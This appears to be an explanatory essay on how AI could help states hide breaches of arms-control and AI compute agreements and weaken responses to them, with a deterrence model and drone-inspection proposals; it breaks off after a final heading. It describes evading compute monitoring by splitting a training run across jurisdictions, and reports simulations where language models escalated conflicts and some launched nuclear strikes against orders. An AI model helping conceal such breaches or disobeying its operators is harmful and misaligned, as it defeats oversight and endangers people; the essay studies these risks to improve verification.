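# How AI could make violations of arms-control and AI agreements harder to detect and cheaper to commit

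## What compliance with an agreement means, and where AI enters

In arms control, states agree with one another to limit the weapons they develop, possess or use. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sorts these limits by the stage at which they apply. Non-proliferation treaties, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, try to keep states from acquiring the technology behind a weapon. The bans on anti-personnel land mines and cluster munitions prohibit making and stockpiling those weapons but don't restrict the underlying technology. New START, the last treaty to cap the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed the weapons but limited their number. Other agreements regulate or forbid a weapon's use in war.

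Security worries about artificial intelligence (AI) have prompted calls for international agreements on AI. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, warned that such agreements might be infeasible even if states could agree on the rules, because they might be unable to verify one another's compliance. AI itself could make verification harder by helping violators hide breaches, and it could reduce the consequences they face once others discover those breaches. Both effects would also apply to older agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

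### From the rule to the response

A breach (also called a violation, or noncompliance) is conduct that an agreement forbids, or a failure to do what it requires. Punishing a breach depends on several steps. The agreement must contain a rule definite enough to break. A party must break it and leave a trace, such as a tremor in the ground or an unexplained demand for electricity. Somebody must detect the trace and recognize it as evidence of a breach. Somebody must also establish who is responsible, which is called attribution. A government or an international body must then accuse the violator, and the other parties must respond, with anything from a protest note to sanctions. A violator can escape punishment if any of these steps fails.

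The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, had an unusually strong chain of rule, detection and attribution. It eliminated an entire class of missiles, so its rule left little room for argument. Missiles are large and have to leave the factory, so inspectors could look for them at the exit. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and watched every truck leaving it to confirm that none carried the banned SS-20 (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). Attribution would have taken no work, because a missile leaving a Soviet plant could only be Soviet.

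Monitoring means collecting information about what a party does. Verification means using that information, along with other available evidence, to judge whether the party is complying. Monitoring can leave doubt about compliance, a problem that arose in the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests, which Daley (2026) retells in the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*. Seismology could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a doubtful signal might call for an on-site inspection, which could also allow espionage. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three inspections a year, while Washington was asking for seven. Each government chose its number according to how much remaining doubt it would accept, not on a seismologist's advice. The treaty that the parties signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

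States can monitor each other without entering each other's territory by using national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and intercepts. Verification of SALT I, the 1972 agreement that limited American and Soviet long-range missiles, relied on these means. According to Tulliu and Schmalberger (2003), in *Coming to Terms with Security*, a lexicon from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, each side promised not to interfere with the other's technical means or hide things to defeat them. The INF Treaty added on-site inspections. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut both sides' strategic arsenals, went further. Tulliu and Schmalberger list nine kinds of on-site inspection under it, including visits to suspect sites and checks that a missile carried no more warheads than the treaty permitted.

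The later links have fewer institutions and procedures behind them. When a state breaks its safeguards commitments to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, the agency's Board of Governors calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the case to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Governments then decide how to respond, and they may do no more than talk. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials met quietly during 2026, on the sidelines of multilateral meetings, to discuss US allegations that China has resumed nuclear testing.

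### Three roles for AI

Daley distinguishes between AI as the object of an agreement, as a tool for monitoring one, and as a means of better evasion.

Daley also works through a deliberately demanding case in which the agreement covers AI itself. Developers build an advanced AI model in a training run, which adjusts the model on data, often for months and on thousands of specialised chips. Engineers measure the computing power used in a run, called compute, in operations (FLOP). In Daley's hypothetical agreement, the United States and China must each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and submit it to monitoring. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters keep tamper-evident records of chip use. A joint secretariat compares those records with chip inventories and, where something looks wrong, requests managed access, meaning inspection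 under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance.

Daley thinks compute suits the purpose because a large training run is fairly visible. It needs chips, power and coordination, and it can produce evidence before the model is finished. The scheme also depends on both governments valuing warning about the other more than surprise, an assumption Daley states openly but does not try to prove. A leader who expected a small advantage to become permanent would have little reason to join. Existing AI rules are of other kinds. They include the 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and national laws that bind AI companies.

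AI can help verify compliance by sifting satellite images and sensor data for activity that does not fit a party's declarations, which reduces the need to put inspectors inside sensitive buildings. For instance, a program might flag a site whose power consumption suggests a large, undeclared data centre. But similar analysis can extract more than the parties agreed to reveal. Daley notes that even a series of summary reports on chip use might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, which gives the inspected side a reason to hand over less.

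Daley names the third role, evasion, but does not work through an example. For instance, a state could use an AI system to plan how to split one very large training run into pieces, each below the declared threshold, and spread them over rented chips in several countries.

He insists that the ways around a compute limit are different problems that break the chain at different places. An undeclared cluster, a group of AI chips that a party has hidden from its monitors, defeats detection. A run spread across firms or jurisdictions may leave plenty of traces that nobody can add up or trace to a single party, so attribution fails. Progress in algorithms weakens the rule itself. If developers learn to get the same abilities out of less compute, a party can stay under the threshold, comply with every clause, and still build what the agreement was meant to prevent. No monitoring system would catch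 this, because the party hasn't broken the agreement.

A treaty on chemical or nuclear weapons does not limit AI itself, so the only roles that matter are helping the inspectors and helping the violator. Which of them gains more from AI is an open question for each type of weapon.

Researchers have recognised the question for some years, though mostly as one item among many. *Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023), a review of the literature on governing powerful AI systems, has a short section on how AI affects the tools of governance. It lists work on how AI affects the general ability to cooperate, the making and enforcement of international law, and arms-control monitoring. All three lines of work share the idea that new technology changes which regimes are politically possible and enforceable. Baker's study instead applies the record of nuclear verification to the problem of checking on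 AI development. Daley's article covers both topics, treating AI as a technology that changes the means of verification and must itself be verified.

### The two sides of political cost

If a state is caught violating an agreement, other parties may impose sanctions, leave the agreement or build up their own forces, and they will trust it less in the next negotiation. A government tempted to cheat weighs these potentially serious consequences and the chance of being caught against what it hopes to gain.

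Accusing another country of a violation can also hurt the accuser. To convince others, it may have to publish a photograph or an intercepted communication, which would show its rival how good its satellites are or where its sources are. The accused may retaliate. If the evidence turns out to be wrong, the accuser will be embarrassed and its next accusation will meet more doubt. A government that knows of a breach may therefore decide to say nothing.

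AI may make it easier to get away with violating an agreement and harder to accuse a violator. Once everybody knows that software can fabricate a convincing satellite image or recording, a guilty government can dismiss a genuine one as a forgery. Its accuser then has to show that the evidence is authentic as well as damning, and the most persuasive way to do so may be to disclose how it was collected, which could expose a secret source. These effects reinforce each other, because a violator suffers little from a breach that no one will name in public. AI could also have the opposite effect. Where automated analysis of commercial satellite pictures is enough to expose a breach, the accuser has no secret source to protect and anyone can repeat the work.

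### How rare verification is

Most arms-control agreements never had a dense system of inspections for AI to threaten. The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University maintains a database of these agreements, described on its page *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues used the database to sort 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 by the oversight they provide.

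| Level of oversight | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Verified compliance | An independent body has rights of access and can confirm what states report |
| Demonstrated compliance | States report on themselves and nobody checks |
| Consultation | Parties can raise concerns, with no binding mechanism behind them |
| None | No provision for oversight |

The bottom level is the largest, with nearly 40% of the agreements. Most agreements with independent verification date from the 1990s. Wan and colleagues count 17 new ones in that decade, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

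These numbers call for some caution because they come from a research sprint, not a peer-reviewed paper. The centre's *AMC Data* page describes the sprint as two days of online work by more than 20 teams in April 2026. The top category is also broader in practice than its definition. Wan and colleagues place SALT among the achievements of independent inspection, although SALT I relied on national technical means. Under the INF Treaty, START I and New START, the inspectors came from the other party, not from an independent body such as the IAEA. The count begins in 1817, many decades before states had satellites or standing inspectorates, so the 40% may partly reflect the age of the treaties. The count also gives every agreement the same weight, however many states or weapons the agreement covers. Classifying SALT differently would not change the broad pattern of a burst of verified agreements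 around the end of the Cold War and very few since.

Even verified treaties differ widely. Another team at the sprint scored 31 agreements on six features, including how deeply inspectors may investigate, whether they are independent of the parties, and whether inspections happen automatically or only on request (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026).

A treaty's limits can outlast its verification, as New START's did. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed the treaty in 2010. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and required each to tell the other when it moved a weapon. An expert quoted in NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no limits...* (2026) says the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 such notifications over the treaty's life. Inspectors from each side also visited the other's missile, bomber and submarine bases.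 These visits stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the caps. For the treaty's last three years, each government therefore had to judge the other's compliance with the caps without inspections.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Trump declined to extend it and wrote that Russia was grossly violating it. He risked little by making the accusation, since he was letting the treaty expire anyway. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have ended in August. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would observe the old limits for as long as the United States did.

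Trump wants a successor that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept limits, since it has a little over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association reports that their joint statement set out no steps towards limits on arsenals. In the meantime, the United States and Russia still have their satellites and intelligence services. Satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone, which inspectors checked under START I.

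## How detection and political cost deter a violation

The end of inspections under New START made it harder for each side to catch the other cheating. Whether cheating is worthwhile also depends on what happens to a government if it is caught. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem when governments were mostly debating how to detect secret nuclear tests. He argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a government only if it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. In a *Foreign Affairs* article the next year, *After Detection – What?* (1961), he wrote that even a very high chance of detection would not stop a government that thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction."

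### What a violator might fear

Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, points out that people usually remember Iklé's title as a rhetorical question, although he tried to answer it. Iklé considered four consequences that a violator might face.

Iklé expected world opinion to do little to deter a violation, because the public forgets quickly. He thought the injured country's political reaction, including economic sanctions, would worry a cautious government more than an adventurous one. Such measures would also be hard to keep up, since the injured country might not want to put its long-term policies at risk over a breach that had already happened.

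The injured country could also take military measures to restore the position it would have been in without the agreement. Under a test ban, it would resume its own tests. Iklé saw that this threat is weak on its own, because a violator gains an advantage if it escapes detection and is no worse off if caught than if the treaty had never existed.

Finally, the injured country could do more than restore the balance. It could treat the breach as proof of hostile intentions, give up on negotiated restraint and build up its forces until the violator was worse off than before. Iklé considered this the most effective deterrent, but he called it a "double sacrifice" because the injured country must spend more on defence and risk a sharper military competition.

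Iklé was writing about two superpowers and mostly about a single treaty. Roberts shows that Iklé's scheme fits some later agreements less well. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and Russia's breach of the ban would not lead it to rebuild that arsenal, so the threat to restore the old balance does not deter violations there. In a treaty with many members, a breach may endanger only the violator's neighbours, and the other members then have little reason to make sacrifices over it.

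### A simple model of the decision to cheat

The algebraic model below is deliberately crude and is meant only to show how detection and punishment combine. It does not come from Iklé or any other author.

Suppose a government expects to gain *g* from a secret breach. The other parties detect the breach in time with probability *p* and, if they do, act on it with probability *q*. If they act, the violator loses *g* plus a further amount *c*, in the same units.

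The violator therefore keeps *g* with probability 1 − *pq* and pays *c* with probability *pq*. On average, a breach pays when (1 − *pq*)*g* is greater than *pqc*, which is the same as saying that

*g* > *pq*(*g* + *c*).

To deter the breach, the other parties need a penalty large enough that

*c*/*g* > 1/(*pq*) − 1.

The table applies this condition to a well-monitored agreement and then weakens it.

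| Case | *p* | *q* | *pq* | Penalty needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good monitoring, firm response | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | more than 0.39*g* |
| Detection half as likely | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | more than 1.78*g* |
| Action half as likely | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.36 | more than 1.78*g* |
| Both half as likely | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.18 | more than 4.56*g* |

Detection and the willingness to act on it matter equally in the formula because it uses only their product. Halving both makes the necessary penalty almost twelve times as large. If *p* falls only from 0.8 to 0.6 and *q* from 0.9 to 0.7, the penalty has to exceed 1.38*g*, about three and a half times the original figure.

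The formula also leads to Iklé's complaint about merely restoring the balance. If that is the only response, the violator loses its gain but nothing more, so *c* is zero and a violation is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of getting away with it.

### Where AI enters the calculation

A violator who uses AI to hide a breach lowers *p*, the probability of detection. A plan to split a large training run into pieces below the declared threshold would have this effect.

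AI can lower *q* by making governments less willing to act on a violation they have detected, either because they doubt the evidence or because proving the violation would expose a secret source. Governments could choose not to act even before AI. NIPP (2018), a study by the US National Institute for Public Policy, lists inaction, accommodation and sanctions among the possible responses to a detected violation.

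A good excuse lowers the penalty that a violator expects, *c*. Suppose that the chance of detection, *p*, is 0.8, the chance that the other parties respond to a detected breach, *q*, is 0.9, and *c* is half of the violator's gain, *g*. The breach then loses 0.08*g* on average, so a calculating government would not commit it. If the government can halve the penalty by blaming a malfunctioning AI system, the same breach gains 0.10*g* on average, even though the other parties are just as likely to detect it and respond.

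AI has the opposite effect when inspectors use it. If it raised *p* from 0.8 to 0.9, with *q* still at 0.9, a penalty of about 0.23*g* would be enough to deter a violation. But if the same technology made accusations easier to dismiss and *q* fell to 0.8, *pq* would return to 0.72 and the benefit would disappear.

### The cost of hiding and the risk of false accusation

The simple model leaves out two things that *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (Lippitz and Strait, 1989) includes in a similar calculation. The paper, from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, examines short-notice inspections for the treaty that became START I.

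The cost of hiding a violation can also deter it. A state that builds forbidden missiles may have to scatter the work over many small factories so that satellites don't notice it. Inspections make hiding more expensive, so they can deter a breach even if inspectors never find anything. The simple model can include this cost, *h*, by subtracting it from the violator's gain whether or not the violator is caught. If *h* is a fifth of *g*, the penalty needed in the well-monitored case falls from 0.39*g* to 0.11*g*. An AI system that made hiding cheap would remove this deterrent, even if it did not make the breach any harder to find.

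The other omission is false accusation. Lippitz and Strait let *x* be the chance that the inspecting side responds to a real evasion and *y* the chance that it leaves an honest party alone. They give successful evasion a value of 1 to the inspected state, and a value of 0 to complying and being accused anyway. Call the value of accepted compliance *a* and the value of evading and being challenged *b*. The state complies as long as

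*ya* > *xb* + (1 − *x*).

Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.1. If the inspecting side leaves an honest party alone 95% of the time (*y* = 0.95), it needs to respond to about 48% of real evasions (*x* = 0.48) to enforce compliance. If *y* falls to 0.70, *x* must rise to about 0.64. False accusations weaken deterrence because a government that expects punishment either way gains less from complying. Acting on thinner evidence raises *x* but lowers *y*, so the inspecting side can't fix a weak monitoring system just by accusing more readily. Only a better system can raise both. Fabricated evidence against an innocent party would lower *y*, as would an automated monitor that raises too many false alarms.

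Lippitz and Strait also found that inspections can backfire by making a response to a violation less likely. Suppose a satellite spots a banned missile and the inspecting side asks to visit the site. The other side moves the missile before the inspectors arrive, so they find an empty building. The inspecting side was right about the missile, but it will now struggle to justify an accusation.

### Detection in time

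The model assumes that a violator loses its gain when others act, which is true only if they act early enough. A violator discovered too late may keep its gain, and the penalty alone must then exceed *g* to deter the violation.

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from 1972, aims for timely detection. Inspectors should notice missing nuclear material soon enough for other states to respond, and the risk of early discovery should discourage anyone from taking it. How quickly inspectors must notice depends on the material. A state might need only days or weeks to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts, while low-enriched uranium would take months of further work, so inspectors have to check the plutonium more often.

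In War on the Rocks, Daley raises the same question about the hypothetical AI compute agreement, asking whether detection would come soon enough to be useful. Suppose a forbidden training run lasts sixteen weeks, and monitors notice something odd after six weeks and take another eight to confirm it. Governments then have two weeks to agree on a response and make the violator stop. If the violator can spend three weeks disputing the authenticity of the records, the run will finish first. The violator then has a trained model, which is far easier to copy and hide than the cluster that produced it. Its rivals can start their own run to restore the balance, but they will be sixteen weeks behind.

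Doubt about evidence can therefore lower *p* as well as *q*, because the violator can finish the work while others argue. Better algorithms and larger clusters would have a similar effect by shortening the run.

### How much uncertainty to accept

An agreement does not need certain detection to deter a violation. When *pq* is one half, any penalty larger than the gain is enough. In the well-monitored case, raising *p* from 0.8 to 1 would lower the penalty needed from 0.39*g* to 0.11*g*, but it might require inspectors to enter every sensitive building in the country. The parties could get the same deterrence by agreeing on a stiffer penalty instead.

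The 1963 dispute, in which Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, shows how hard it can be to settle for less than certainty. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that seismographs recorded a hundred doubtful tremors a year, that inspectors picked among them at random, and that a visit always established whether a tremor was a test. If one of the tremors was a secret test, three inspections would have had a 3% chance of finding it, and seven would have had a 7% chance. Neither would have done much to deter a single test.

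A programme of ten tests a year would have been easier to detect. The three inspections in the Soviet proposal would have had a 27% chance of catching at least one test, and the seven in the American proposal a 53% chance. With *q* at 0.9, the penalty would have had to exceed 3.1*g* under the Soviet proposal and 1.1*g* under the American one. In practice, inspectors would have used other intelligence to choose the most suspicious sites first, so the chance of detection would probably have been higher under both proposals.

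On these assumptions, four extra inspections would have made a real difference, but the arithmetic cannot show whether seven were enough or three too few. That depends on how much the Soviet Union would have gained from secret tests and how severely the United States was prepared to respond.

In *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, Chayes (2006) suggests that the world might have had a comprehensive test ban if the United States had accepted fewer inspections, although the United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. She sensibly judges an imperfect verification system by whether it leaves a country more or less secure than it would otherwise be. The treaty the two countries did sign left out underground tests, so both remained free to conduct them openly. For that to be better for the United States than a comprehensive ban, a few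 undetected Soviet tests would have had to be very valuable to the Soviet Union.

Iraq offers some evidence that imperfect inspections can work. Chayes says one can argue that the presence of inspectors until 1998 helped persuade Saddam Hussein to get rid of his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The inspectors' effect is hard to separate from that of the sanctions Iraq was under at the time.

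A party can also tolerate more uncertainty when a violator would gain less from a breach. Chayes notes that during the Cold War, each superpower had so many nuclear weapons that a slight imbalance could not threaten the other. A government would have gained little from a few hidden missiles, so even a modest penalty could deter it from building them. Lippitz and Strait therefore counted deterrence as effective if it prevented evasions large enough to matter militarily.

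Limits on AI may not have this advantage. If a government believes that a lead in advanced AI would last, a possibility Daley raises, its *g* is enormous, and the penalty has to grow in proportion. Even with *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.9, the others would need to impose a penalty equal to 39% of the value of lasting dominance. Few governments could credibly threaten that, especially against a rival about to become stronger than they are.

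### Compliance without punishment

The model assumes that every government will cheat whenever it expects to gain from doing so. Many scholars of international law think this is wrong about most governments. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states tend to keep their agreements. A state usually signs a treaty because it serves the state's interests, and officials then build it into domestic law and routine instead of continually reconsidering it. Governments also feel some obligation to keep their promises and want others to trust them in later negotiations.

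Supporters of this view, known as the managerial school, do not see most breaches as deliberate. Downs summarises their explanation in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* before criticising it. They argue that states break rules mainly because the rules are ambiguous or the states lack the means to comply. If so, clearer rules and practical help will do more good than sanctions. For example, an AI company that honestly miscounts the compute it used across several data centres needs a better way to count, because a penalty can't deter a breach the company didn't choose to commit.

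Enforcement theorists, by contrast, trust in monitoring and sanctions. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states mostly comply and that formal enforcement has played little part in it. But they argue that treaties often require little more than states would have done anyway. High compliance with such treaties is weak evidence of how states would behave under a demanding one. In the terms of the model, the good record comes largely from agreements where *g* was small.

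The historical record is disputed. Chayes finds few violations of the Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. Roberts finds marked noncompliance in every decade after Iklé wrote, some of it egregious and much of it Soviet. They differ partly because Chayes covers the two-party agreements, whose commitments she herself calls shallow, while Roberts includes treaties with many members, among them the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union broke on a large scale. This contrast fits the enforcement theorists' argument better than the managerial one but does not prove it. Violators of the biological weapons ban had more to gain, but they were also less likely to be caught because the ban had no inspectors.

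The managerial school is probably right about routine compliance with rules that require little sacrifice from a government. Its account is less reassuring for agreements that require a state to give up a large military or economic advantage, which are the AI agreements people most want to verify. Even then, law and habit can make a breach harder. A government that has written a compute limit into its own law needs officials and engineers to break that law in secret, and any of them might reveal the breach. That raises both *p* and the effort needed to hide the violation. This protection weakens if AI lets the government do the work with fewer people.

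The model also leaves out the second purpose of verification, reassuring states that comply, which Chayes distinguishes from deterring violators. Lippitz and Strait mention that a state might commit small evasions as a hedge, in case the other side abandons the treaty. Better concealment could therefore lead to breaches by states that never use it, because a government that can no longer see what its rival is doing may start to hedge in this way even if neither side wanted to cheat at first.

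Nobody can measure these quantities very precisely. Lippitz and Strait warn that because governments are divided and their values keep changing, it is impossible to say exactly what odds of detection would enforce compliance. Deterrence depends on a government's own estimates of *p*, *q* and *c*, which may be too high or too low. A leader who wrongly believes that AI can hide a training run may order one, and rivals will then detect a violation that they failed to deter.

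## Why breaches of rules on military AI are hard to see

The chance of detecting a breach depends heavily on what an agreement limits. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but not the software that controls when a drone fires. To check that software, an inspector would have to get close to the weapon, and governments have good reasons to keep foreign inspectors away.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

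Inspections that show whether a state is complying with an agreement can also expose its military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, quoted in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, see this tension as an important obstacle to arms control. Suppose a state lets a rival's inspectors count the tanks at a base. The count may show that the state is keeping to its limit, but the inspectors will also learn where the tanks are and how well they are guarded, which would help the rival in a war.

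Inspectors need a minimum level of access to notice cheating, and there is a maximum that the inspected state can safely allow. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no inspection arrangement will satisfy both sides, even if both would be better off with fewer weapons.

Two properties of a technology strongly affect these quantities. The first, distinguishability, is how easily others can tell its military use from its civilian use, and it affects *d*. A battleship has heavy armour and large guns that a cargo ship lacks, so a rival can tell them apart without going aboard. The two uses are harder to tell apart when the military and civilian versions look alike, come from the same production lines or operate in the same places, or when the owner can quickly convert one into the other.

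Integration, meaning how widely a state's armed forces and civilian economy use the technology, affects *s*. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about the rest of a country's army, but one at a drone factory might learn the trade secrets of commercial drones and how many military ones the country could build in a war. Technologies that are hard to distinguish and highly integrated fall into what political scientists call a "dead zone", where inspectors need more access than governments will grant.

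### Testing the theory on past negotiations

The researchers who developed this theory tested it on 24 weapon technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Some technologies changed over time, so the test covered 29 cases. The researchers rated every case high or low on each of the two properties, then examined whether states had reached agreements and what monitoring they had accepted.

| Type of technology | Cases | What the researchers found |
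|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Agreements faced few technical obstacles, as with long-range missiles in SALT I |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Some agreements, with intrusive inspections for nuclear technology |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Many agreements, which relied on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Almost no agreements |

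Long-range missiles became easier to control once they could be distinguished from space rockets. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze in 1964, Soviet space rockets and military missiles shared boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted inspectors at both space and military facilities, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. American intelligence could tell them apart, and American negotiators stopped demanding inspections.

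Early satellites did a few recognisable jobs, and the 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit had no verification provisions. During the 1970s spacecraft became more versatile, and one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections of space systems could reveal too much.

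These two histories are better evidence than the totals in the table because they show the same rivals succeeding or failing as a technology changed, but relations between the superpowers were changing too. The researchers also assigned the ratings themselves, and in five of the 29 cases they could not separate the effect of technology from other causes.

They predict that AI will fall into the dead zone, but their test did not include AI. It excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, as AI often does. The prediction is still plausible, since AI has many civilian uses and a weapon that uses it may look like one that does not. The one agreement they found in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet breach of it suggests that states can sign a treaty on such a technology without being able to enforce it.

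### What an inspector could examine

Under a rule that a human must approve each use of force, an armed drone could still fly itself, search for targets and suggest one, but it could not fire until an operator agreed.

An inspector might begin by looking for the specialised chips that run AI programs, as Mittelsteadt (2021) suggests in *AI Verification*, an early attempt to design checks for such rules. If the drone's weapons-release system has no such chip and no connection to a part that has one, AI probably does not control it. This check exposes few design secrets, but it could miss a breach, because ordinary processors can also run AI programs, though more slowly, and may be good enough for a small drone. Finding an AI chip would not prove a breach, since the rule allows AI to navigate and find targets. A radio link would show only that the drone could ask an operator for approval.

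Inspectors under the INF Treaty could distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside, by detecting the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that AI has no comparable test. Researchers are studying what happens inside AI models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

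Whether the drone waits for approval depends on its software, so the inspector would want to read that too. But weapons software is long and secret, and even skilled engineers often cannot decipher the parts that come from machine learning. Mittelsteadt proposes leaving most of it unread. He divides a weapon into "quarantine zones", which stay closed and which inspectors assume may contain AI, and "verification zones", which inspectors may open. In the drone, fuel management could be a quarantine zone, but weapons release would have to be a verification zone.

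The inspector then traces every route by which an order to fire can reach the release system. If an order could come from a quarantine zone, the drone fails the inspection, because AI might have sent that order. The drone passes if all orders go through a short checkpoint program that accepts the order to fire only from the operator. The same checkpoint could accept target coordinates from an AI navigation system.

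This is a promising way to reduce *d*, the access that inspectors need. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that the parts of existing weapons may be too interconnected to separate, that checkpoints could slow a weapon down, and that opening some of its code could help a rival hack it. Another difficulty is that the trail has to end at a person. If an AI program at the command post can send the operator's approval, the drone will still look compliant. Inspectors would then have to check the command post too, which is likely to be even more sensitive than the drone.

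Even a thorough inspection shows only how the weapon worked that day. Suppose a technician later changes the checkpoint program so that the drone fires unless the operator objects within five seconds. The change might take a few lines of code. The drone would keep the same shape, weight, chips and radio link, but it would now break the rule. An army could load the new program onto a thousand drones and restore the old one before the next inspection, far faster than it could build and hide a new missile or enrichment plant.

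The inspector could also look for evidence of how the army uses its drones. The drones' logs might record each approval, but the army controls the logs. The inspector could watch operators approve every shot during an exercise, but this would show only that the drone can work in the permitted way, not that the army will use it that way in war. Debris from a real strike might contain chips, sensors and perhaps some memory, which would help to establish what the drone could do. But the operator would have given or withheld approval somewhere else, so the wreckage would hold at most a record of an order the drone had received.

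The circumstances of a strike might give better evidence of whether a person approved it. If a drone hit a moving vehicle while jamming had cut the drone's radio link, nobody could have approved the shot at that moment. The army could reply that an operator had approved the target before the jamming began. Whether the strike broke the rule would then depend on how the rule defined approval.

### Keeping a weapon compliant after the inspection

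Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors record a cryptographic hash of the approved code, a short string of characters computed from it by a mathematical function. The same code always produces the same hash, and even a tiny change to the code produces a very different one. Because it is impractical to reconstruct the code from the hash, inspectors could keep the hash without keeping the program's secrets. On a later visit, they could compare it with the hash of the program they found. A device on the weapon could also compute the hash at intervals and broadcast it.

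A matching hash is reassuring only if it comes from the code that controls the weapon, and a cheating state might keep a clean copy for the device to read. A different hash shows that the code has changed but not how, so an honest repair would trigger the same alarm as a breach. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* warns that a software update just before a conflict could lead other states to assume a violation. In the earlier model, such false alarms weaken deterrence.

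Engineers could instead build the approval requirement into read-only memory or a purpose-made chip. An army would then have to replace a part to break the rule, which is slower than changing code and easier to discover. Honest mistakes would also be harder to correct. Mittelsteadt also suggests measuring the faint radiation that electronics emit as they run a program and looking for departures from the expected pattern. He offers these as ideas for engineers to investigate, and assumes that a state with enough money and determination could deceive inspectors.

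Hashing could also protect a record of how the weapon was used. In a tamper-evident engagement record, each entry might contain the sensor data, the operator's identity and the times of approval and firing. If *e*ₙ is the latest entry and *H* the hash function, the record's new hash would be

*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

Each hash depends on the one before it, so altering an old entry would change every later hash. The army could deposit the latest hash with a neutral body each day and disclose the entries only in a dispute. Anyone comparing the disclosed entries with the deposited hashes could then tell whether the army had altered an entry after the deposit.

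Such a record would show that nobody had altered an entry, but not that the entry was true. The army could leave out a strike, or let a program enter the approval. Inspectors might notice missing strikes by comparing the record with the number of munitions fired, but an army at war would want to keep that number secret. Even a complete and accurate record might not show whether the operator had exercised any judgement. Someone who approved sixty strikes in ten minutes would have averaged ten seconds on each. That may satisfy a rule that requires human approval but doesn't specify how long or how carefully the human must think.

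Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI researchers should help arms-control specialists develop better tools. States would first have to agree on which parts of a system inspectors could see, such as its code, training data or logs. Fujimoto and Benz worry, too, that an AI system could deceive its own operators. They cite simulations by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models acting as national decision-makers all tended to escalate conflicts. In later simulations by Xu and colleagues, some models launched nuclear strikes against orders. Both sets of simulations were games, played by models that have since been replaced, so they are weak evidence about weapons in service. But if a deployed system did behave this way, a government could break an agreement without meaning to and be unable to explain why. A government that broke an agreement deliberately could also falsely blame its AI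 system.

One of their research proposals is to limit the compute behind military AI. They suspect that compute is more closely related to danger in military systems than in AI generally, but nobody has tested this. One reason for doubt is that a small drone might select targets with an ordinary processor. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify than biological weapons, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

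### The case for narrow limits

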